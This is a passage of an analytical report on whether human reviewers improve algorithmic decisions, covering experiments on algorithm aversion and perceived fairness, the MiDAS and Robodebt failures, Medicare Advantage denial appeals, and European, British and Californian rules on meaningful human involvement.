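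When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

The officers evidently didn't follow the score mechanically, but the experiment can't rule out that showing them the higher of two different scores improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Only about 4% of applicants got in when the officers saw the lower score, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect extends to about one percentage point.

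Officers can also resist a score without correcting it. An officer who ignored the scores entirely would produce an effect of zero without noticing any mistakes. Lee, Alvero and colleagues say they can't tell such officers from those who took the score seriously but discounted small differences.

The officers' working conditions differed from those of most reviewers who only approve. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had no access to the letters. The university told them to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and it never used the score as a cut-off. They also had to make their own decisions, because a score of 7 isn't a decision they could approve. The experiment didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered.

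### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green thinks that requiring a human reviewer can cause harm even when the reviewer's own actions don't. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each output. Others require officials to keep their discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

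Green's first objection is that people can't do what these rules ask of them. They defer to an algorithm's wrong outputs, and when they override it, they usually make the result worse. The usual remedies also work poorly. In several experiments Green cites, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

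His second objection follows from the first. If a critic says an algorithm is biased or inaccurate, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. That answer makes it easier for the agency to adopt an algorithm it should have fixed or rejected. When a decision turns out badly, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved it, though her superiors chose the system and set her workload.

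Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. Judges had to keep their discretion and see a list of warnings about the score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS. Green replies that there is no point in using a score if it may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway, and that it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

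The court could answer that a score might change other sentences even if it didn't change this one. But a defendant whose sentence the score does change then depends entirely on the judge's ability to tell a good score from a bad one, which Green has good reason to doubt.

But Green's first objection is too sweeping. The screeners in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores. Green mentions them, but contrasts them with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The admissions officers also didn't pass on much arbitrary variation, although Lee, Alvero and colleagues warn against reading this as a general endorsement of human review. Both groups had information of their own and a real decision to make.

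The second objection, that oversight policies legitimise bad systems, is plausible but harder to establish. It would require evidence that agencies would have rejected those systems if nobody had promised a human reviewer, and Green shows only what the policies require. A supporter of oversight rules could add that some agencies adopt bad systems with hardly any human review, and that the results can be even worse.

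Green would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using either. He doesn't want to hand the decisions to machines. His argument is strongest when it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which shouldn't get credit for a reviewer until it has shown that the reviewer catches errors.

### MiDAS

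Michigan's unemployment agency took the reviewer out of many fraud cases. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two didn't match, the system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

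The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years, and Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS made 40,195 of the findings by itself, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, Michigan falsely accused people of fraud about 44,000 times.

The lower figure is some support for human involvement, though the agency didn't choose at random which cases its staff handled. But more than four in ten of the accusations staff handled were still false.

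Individual disputes were slow to expose this. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, often after the deadline to appeal had passed. Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. It didn't finish its review until August 2017, nearly four years after the launch. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022.

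### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and became largely automatic the next year. The welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves. If they didn't, the system typically spread their annual income evenly across the year and billed them for any benefits they seemed to have been overpaid based on that average.

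Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second. Averaged over the whole year, her income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she had truthfully reported nothing. Anyone who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake. But the department had increased its interventions from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than its staff could investigate.

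In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped one person while the department kept billing others by the same method. It didn't stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

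In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. That total may include money people did owe, but the government had no lawful basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone. Carney's ruling shows that appeals are a weak warning system, because an agency can lose an appeal, correct that one decision and keep the rule that produced it.

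### Medicare Advantage

Patients challenge few of the denials that American health insurers issue, but the insurers overturn most of those that are challenged. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the federal government's own Medicare cover, which is mostly for people over 65. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization, for some kinds of care.

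According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Insurers use AI in some reviews, but these public figures don't separate those denials from the ones staff made unaided. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), also covers insurers' refusals to pay for care. Most of the wrong refusals came from staff errors, such as overlooking a document, and from badly programmed or outdated systems.

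| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Government-run Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

In 2024, patients appealed about 470,000 denials, and about 380,000 of those (80.7%) were reversed. Another 3.6 million denials were never appealed. The 80.7% rate can't be applied to them, because patients choose which denials to appeal. KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document.

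A random sample of denials gives a better idea of how often they are wrong, because it includes cases nobody appealed. HHS OIG had experts check 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

If the same rate applied in 2024, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. Even if all 380,000 reversals corrected wrong denials, about 150,000 wrong denials still stood. If most reversals were really about missing paperwork, the number was closer to 530,000. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and five years older than the appeals data. But it suggests that there can be many errors even when there are few disputes, since patients and doctors appealed fewer than 1% of all decisions.

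AHIP, the insurers' trade group, said the inspector general's findings gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). AHIP is right about the scale, since 13% of the 5% denied is well under 1% of all requests. But that doesn't help the patients affected or explain why so many appeals succeed.

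The pattern is most extreme for skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients recovering after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for this care in June 2024. Of every 1,000 denials, patients and providers appealed 180 and won 171. If only about one in five of the 820 unappealed denials was wrong, the insurers left as many errors in place as they corrected.

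One contractor, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Appeals succeeded much less often for other kinds of care after a hospital stay, at 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ASHE, a hospital engineering society.

An overturn rate also depends on who checks the person hearing the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, at the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that rejects an appeal must automatically send the case to an independent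 reviewer. The other two have no such rule. The inspector general has suggested that insurers review an appeal more carefully when an outsider will see it next, so some of the difference may come from more careful reviews of appeals rather than worse denials.

The 67% covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, so it can't be compared directly with the 80.7% for 2024. The new rules also let insurers publish the success rate of appeals without the number of appeals. An insurer that reversed nine of ten appealed denials would report the same 90% as one that reversed 90,000 of 100,000.

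## Do people trust a decision more when a human can change it?

Appeal rates don't measure trust. Patients appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials, but those who don't appeal may still distrust the insurer. To measure trust, researchers have to ask people about a decision or watch what they choose to rely on, and the results depend on whom they study. A caseworker who uses a risk score may want to be able to correct it, the claimant may want someone to listen to her, and a member of the public outside the case may just want to know that a person was involved.

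### Users who see an algorithm err

People often give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this tendency and tested it in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

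The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off they were, another saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

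The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen its results. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

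The same thing happened in a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Participants who knew nothing about the model's performance mostly chose it, so these results don't show that people dislike algorithms from the start. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol failed to replicate an earlier finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) suggests that the type of task partly explains whether people show algorithm aversion or a preference for the algorithm, which researchers call "algorithm appreciation". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that people seem warier of algorithms in subjective or emotional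 tasks because they think algorithms overlook individual circumstances.

### How much control do users need?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. Participants had to predict students' percentile ranks in a maths test, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. After learning that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, they chose between using it and relying only on their own predictions.

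| Changes allowed to the model's predictions | Chose the model, 288 people in a laboratory | Chose the model, 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, for 10 of the 20 students | 73% | Not tested |

Letting participants change the model's predictions by up to two percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points. A change that small hardly matters when the predictions are typically off by 17.5 percentiles, and these participants changed them by only 1.3 on average.

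People who could adjust the model made smaller errors, but mainly because more of them used it instead of their own predictions, which were much worse. A third experiment assigned each of 818 people a method, to separate the effect of using the model from the effect of adjusting it. Participants who had to accept the model's predictions made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely.

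In a second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for those who worked alone, 20.3 for those who changed the model's predictions freely, 17.9 for those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles, and 18.2 for those who used them unchanged.

With these figures we can estimate how much harm people's changes could do before it outweighed the benefit of getting them to use the model. Let *a* be the share of people who use a fixed model and *b* the share who use an adjustable one. Let *h* be the average error of people working alone, *m* the model's average error, and *d* the error that people's changes add to it. The average error is *am* + (1 − *a*)*h* with the fixed model and *b*(*m* + *d*) + (1 − *b*)*h* with the adjustable one. Adjustment therefore helps if:

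*d* < (1 − *a*/*b*)(*h* − *m*)

If *a* is 47% and *b* is 70%, as in the online experiment, people's changes can add about two percentiles of error before they cancel the benefit. Unlimited changes added about that much, while limited ones added none. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and because people in the second round chose their own methods.

The argument for adjustment fails if everybody has to use the model anyway, because *a* and *b* in the formula are then both 100% and nothing offsets any harm from people's changes. Hiring managers and bail judges can usually ignore a recommendation, so it may be worth letting them adjust it. An agency that applies a score automatically doesn't have to persuade its staff to use it.

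Letting people adjust a model's predictions may also make them more willing to leave the model alone later. In the third experiment, participants who had been able to change the predictions were more satisfied with the process, and 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged in the second round, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to. However, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* cites research in which control over the process or the output reduced aversion to algorithms, but control over the input didn't.

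People like having some control over human advice too. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered predictions from either the model or another participant, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants change the predictions by up to five percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other participant's from 21% to 41%. Participants were more willing to use the model than a person of the same stated accuracy, which looks more like algorithm appreciation than algorithm aversion.

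All these participants were doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars at most, and they had no information beyond what the model used. A doctor or judge with years of experience might want far more control than a two-percentile adjustment, and might have better reasons for using it.

### People whose case is being decided

A defendant or benefit claimant usually can't choose whether an algorithm is involved. Psychologists who study how such people react distinguish a fair result from a fair procedure, which they call procedural justice. People tend to think a procedure is fairer if they can give their side, and if the decision-maker is neutral, treats them with respect and gives reasons. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair.

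Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how much perceived fairness depends on having a human judge. They asked Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing proceedings. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision.

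Participants thought human judges were fairer than algorithms, but a hearing raised their ratings of both. An algorithm that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human who didn't. Participants evidently didn't consider a hearing before an algorithm meaningless, though the legal philosopher Lon Fuller might have objected that a hearing is pointless if the judge can't respond to arguments.

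This comparison is useful to a tribunal that now decides cases from documents alone because it has no time for hearings. It is less useful to a criminal court, where a human judge would also hold a hearing and would presumably still seem fairer.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained the gap between human and algorithmic judges better than their beliefs about whether the judge had understood the person or let them speak. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia infer that the gap might eventually close if algorithms prove more accurate. But that analysis was exploratory, and in experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost confidence in a more accurate model once they saw its mistakes. The same could happen with algorithmic judges, since courts' mistakes are often publicized.

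In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of human review in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. According to a seminar announcement, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, they also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

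Giving a human the final say eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because adding a judge is less reassuring to people who distrust judges. The racial gap in Kentucky's bail overrides suggests that their distrust may be justified.

More human involvement can also make automated decisions seem fairer outside court. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) found this in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, using similar descriptions of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Giving reasons can help too, according to a 2026 paper by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam.

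The main weakness of the courtroom experiments is that participants read about a stranger's case instead of awaiting a decision in their own. A defendant who might go to jail would probably care a great deal whether the judge had spent two minutes or two hours on his file. The experiments also compared only ways of making the first decision, but many claimants deal with a human only if they appeal.

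### Spectators and automated referees

Sports spectators also tend to favour a mixture of people and machines. American baseball fans wanted the machine to have some role but umpires to keep making the first call. The Dutch seem to feel the same about sport in general. Helberger and Zarouali's *‘Voetbal Hoort niet bij Robots’* ("Football doesn't belong with robots") reports a survey of 1,009 people, representative of the Dutch population, that Ipsos carried out in April and May 2021.

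| Statement about referees | Share who agreed, or said it was likely |
|---|---|
| I would accept an AI referee's decision | 62% |
| I would accept a human referee's decision made with AI support | 77% |
| I trust an AI referee to be right | 64% |
| I trust a human referee to be right | 71% |
| The human should have the last word | 74% |
| The AI should always have the last word | 36% |
| An AI system should check the human referee | 63% |

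When respondents had to choose the fairer referee, 53% chose the human and 47% the AI. Those who chose the AI mostly said it would be unbiased, while those who chose the human mostly said a person could judge the context. One respondent preferred a human to call fouls and a machine to decide whether the ball was in or out, which is close to the distinction between judgement calls and measured calls.

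The share of respondents who wanted the human to have the last word and the share who wanted the AI to have it add up to 110%. At least a tenth therefore agreed with both, so some of these opinions can't have been very firm. More people trusted the human overall, but 16% strongly agreed that the AI would be right, compared with 10% for the human.

For a master's thesis, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Autonomous Referees in Sports*, Campos (2025) surveyed 146 people with an interest in sport. About 40% were comfortable with fully automated refereeing, and about three-quarters wanted a human available to override the machine. Campos recruited the respondents through friends, family, social media and two refereeing contacts, so the percentages may not apply to other people.

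Campos also concludes that people didn't necessarily consider sports with more objective rules better suited to automation, but the evidence for this is weak. The thesis compared people by their main sport, such as football or tennis, and found no significant difference in how comfortable they were with automated referees in general. That doesn't show what the same person thinks about automating different sports. When asked more directly, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that some sports, such as tennis and volleyball, suit automation better than others.

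### Does trust lead to fewer complaints?

In sport, these preferences don't predict complaints well. Many supporters complain about VAR, even though a human referee has the last word and other officials use technology to check him, which is close to what most of the Dutch respondents wanted. Goal-line technology causes hardly any disputes, even though referees simply follow its signal and only 36% of respondents would always give a machine the last word.

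This comparison is imperfect because goal-line technology makes only calls that depend on measurement, while the survey asked about referees in general. But it suggests that the kind of call affects the number of disputes more than people's general preference for a human does.

The evidence from baseball looks more encouraging. Fans and players preferred the challenge system, and ejections over balls and strikes then fell sharply. But the system also gave players a permitted way to object, so ejections may have fallen because players now tap their helmets to challenge a call instead of shouting, even if they trust umpires no more than before.

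More trust could lead to more formal complaints. A claimant who trusts an office may accept its decision, but she may also appeal because she expects someone to read her letter. If she distrusts the office, she may appeal or decide that there is no point. People may also stay silent without trusting the decision, as the MiDAS cases in Michigan showed. In sport, complaints don't necessarily express distrust, since just over half of the Dutch respondents agreed that opposing the referee's decisions is part of the game.

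The strongest evidence about behaviour is for users, because Dietvorst and colleagues observed which predictions people relied on when money was at stake. The courtroom experiments and the referee surveys recorded only opinions. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, a later version of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's paper, cites research by Tyler that links perceived fairness to legitimacy and compliance with the law. But people can comply with a decision and still appeal against it.

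A benefits agency could test how human review affects trust and appeals by randomly assigning similar cases to an automated decision, a brief human review or a hearing, then asking claimants how fair the process was and counting appeals. It would also need to re-check a random sample of decisions from each group for errors. If brief review reduced appeals but not errors, the agency would have fewer disputes only because more people had accepted wrong decisions.

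### Trust that the reviewer hasn't earned

The finding that even a minimal human review makes an algorithm seem as fair as a human judge is useful, but it also means an agency could reassure the public by paying someone to approve whatever the algorithm produced. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this human-washing and warn that nominal oversight may legitimise seriously flawed systems.

Their result gives some support to Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms, though it concerns public opinion rather than what agencies adopt.

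Participants may have accepted a brief review because they assumed that a judge who skims a recommendation will still notice a glaring mistake. The Claude Code experiment suggests that this assumption can be too optimistic. But a judge deciding on a prison sentence may well look harder than someone reviewing a command on a screen.

In the adjustment experiments, letting people change a prediction by two percentiles gave them almost no control, yet it made many more of them willing to use the model. They benefited because the model predicted better than they did. The same permission might make them just as willing to use a bad model, especially if they never saw its results.

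Researchers could test whether people still trust a nominal reviewer when they know how many of the algorithm's errors she catches. They could tell some participants that she catches 90%, tell others that she catches 10%, and give the rest no figure. If the low figure made the process seem less fair, agencies that had to publish their own figures would have a reason to improve their reviews. If it made no difference, an agency that cared only about public trust would gain nothing by paying for better reviews.

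## What does the law require of the person who intervenes?

If a token reviewer is enough to reassure the public, an agency has little reason to pay for a better one unless the law requires it. European, British and Californian laws all require more than a token reviewer in at least some cases. But they are much clearer about when a person must be involved than about what that person needs in order to do the job well.

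The laws impose two duties, oversight and review. Oversight means that a person monitors the system or checks its outputs before a decision takes effect. Review means that a person reconsiders an automated decision when someone who has received it asks. For example, a bank provides oversight if a loan officer checks each refusal before it goes out, and review if it sends refusals automatically but lets applicants ask an officer to reconsider.

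### Europe's right to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A benefits agency will usually rely on a law instead. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

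Article 22 also doesn't say what the human has to know or how long they have to spend on a case. European data protection authorities partly filled this gap in 2017 with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than a token review. The person should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee just approve every score.

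These rights apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a loan officer examined an application properly but made the wrong decision, the applicant can't use Article 22 to demand a review. Organisations therefore have a strong incentive to describe their staff's involvement as meaningful.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces scores that lenders use. The agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that its own staff made the decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This test is sensible because it depends on how much the score influences the result, whoever formally decides. But it is hard to apply, since a high rate of agreement between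 scores and loan decisions doesn't show whether the lender checked the scores. Under the ruling, an applicant can ask the agency for human intervention, but the agency's reviewer can only correct the score, and the lender still decides on the loan.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must submit any trade secret claim to an authority or a court. An Austrian court followed this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

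That ruling helps the applicant more than the reviewer. An applicant who knows how a system reached its result can correct the facts it got wrong. If the Australians billed under Robodebt had known that the department had averaged their annual income, they would have known to send payslips. But the ruling doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will understand the system or have time to read the payslips.

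### Uber's drivers

Regulators can issue large fines under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and not telling the drivers enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

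Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension.

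Even if Uber is right about its review process, a review after the suspension doesn't make the suspension a human decision. Article 22 provides the right to contest as a safeguard for automated decisions that one of its exceptions allows. A driver whom the system wrongly suspends also loses income until someone reviews the case.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

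The Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement. The regulations could exclude token reviews or allow a quick glance to count.

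The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition even if the officer who could have stepped in never does. The police face a stricter rule. They can withhold the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect may therefore get a review without knowing about it or being able to tell the reviewer anything.

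The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more specific. In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it says that the person should:

- assess the decision while it can still be changed;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

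These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks don't count. The organisation should also record what the person did. In one of the ICO's examples, a human resources manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data before deciding to issue a warning for lateness. The guidance requires the person to have information and authority, but it sets no minimum time for each case.

When the ICO looked at automated recruitment, it found that many employers failed this standard. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager chose who advanced to the next stage. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

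That is a good way to apply the test, because a manager who reads only green applications may notice a weak candidate the software overrated but will almost never find a good one it underrated. The employer can either have someone properly consider every candidate, or accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

The Act is in force, but the guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and in November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice that courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027.

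### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Companies that build these systems must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

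These rules require the overseer to have more information and authority than Article 22 of the GDPR does. They don't mention time to review each case, though a regulator might reasonably read "support" to include it. Otherwise, an office could comply by giving a well-trained overseer every power in Article 14 of the AI Act, even if it also assigned them 200 cases a day.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably less useful than it sounds, given Green's evidence that the bias persists after training.

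The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology.

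To apply the accuracy test to a second reviewer, suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of wrong matches and 4% of correct ones, and judges independently. Either of them can reject a match, so together they reject 1 − 0.4² = 84% of wrong matches and 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% of correct ones. Adding the second reviewer reduces total errors only if more than about 14% of the matches are wrong. Below that rate, a second reviewer may still be worthwhile if stopping an innocent person is worse than missing someone on the watchlist. The 84% is optimistic because two people looking at the same pair of faces will often make the same mistake.

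The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A 2026 package of amendments, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a bill separate from the Omnibus, which left the article unchanged. Data protection authorities read the existing article as a ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions, that applies even if nobody objects. The Commission's version would instead list when an organisation may make such decisions. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. In October 2026 Rijo still described the existing text as the law.

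### California's rule on dismissals

California's new law is narrower but more specific about the evidence a reviewer should use. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. It can't use the system's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

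The reviewer can therefore veto the use of the output. However, the law lets her corroborate the output with the same data the system used. If a faulty badge reader records a punctual employee as late, for example, the badge records will match the system's output. Asking the employee's supervisor or colleagues would be a better check. The law lists evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence, but doesn't require any of them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required "an independent investigation", which would have been much better protection.

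The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the output was only one of several factors. But in a legal case, the employer has to prove this or show that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which some employers could find cheaper than a careful review, though the state can also seek other remedies.

Under California's law, dismissed employees must receive a notice saying that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated its output. They can ask for a description of their own data. The law requires human oversight of the decision but doesn't entitle employees to have someone else review it. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the law also excludes hiring and independent contractors, both of which a bill that the governor vetoed in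 2025 would have covered. Drivers like Uber's would therefore have no protection under the law if they were contractors.

### Do any of these rules prevent wrongful overrides?

| Rule | Information for the reviewer | Time for each case | Authority | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | All the relevant data | Not specified | Can change the decision | Since 2018 |
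| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Since February 2026 |
| UK draft guidance | Relevant data, plus training | Not specified | Can change the decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not specified | Can disregard or reverse the output | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | The system's own data or other evidence | Not specified | Can block use of the output | From July 2027 |

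None of these rules sets a threshold for how wrong an output must look before a person may change it, such as football's "clear and obvious error". The AI Act offers some protection against wrongful overrides by requiring that overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly, but its only warning about bias is about trusting the machine too much.

The ICO once gave more useful advice, suggesting that reviewers should have a healthy scepticism and a sense of how often the system could be wrong, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Knowing how often the system could be wrong is important because scepticism alone may lead reviewers to reverse more of the correct outputs as well as the wrong ones.

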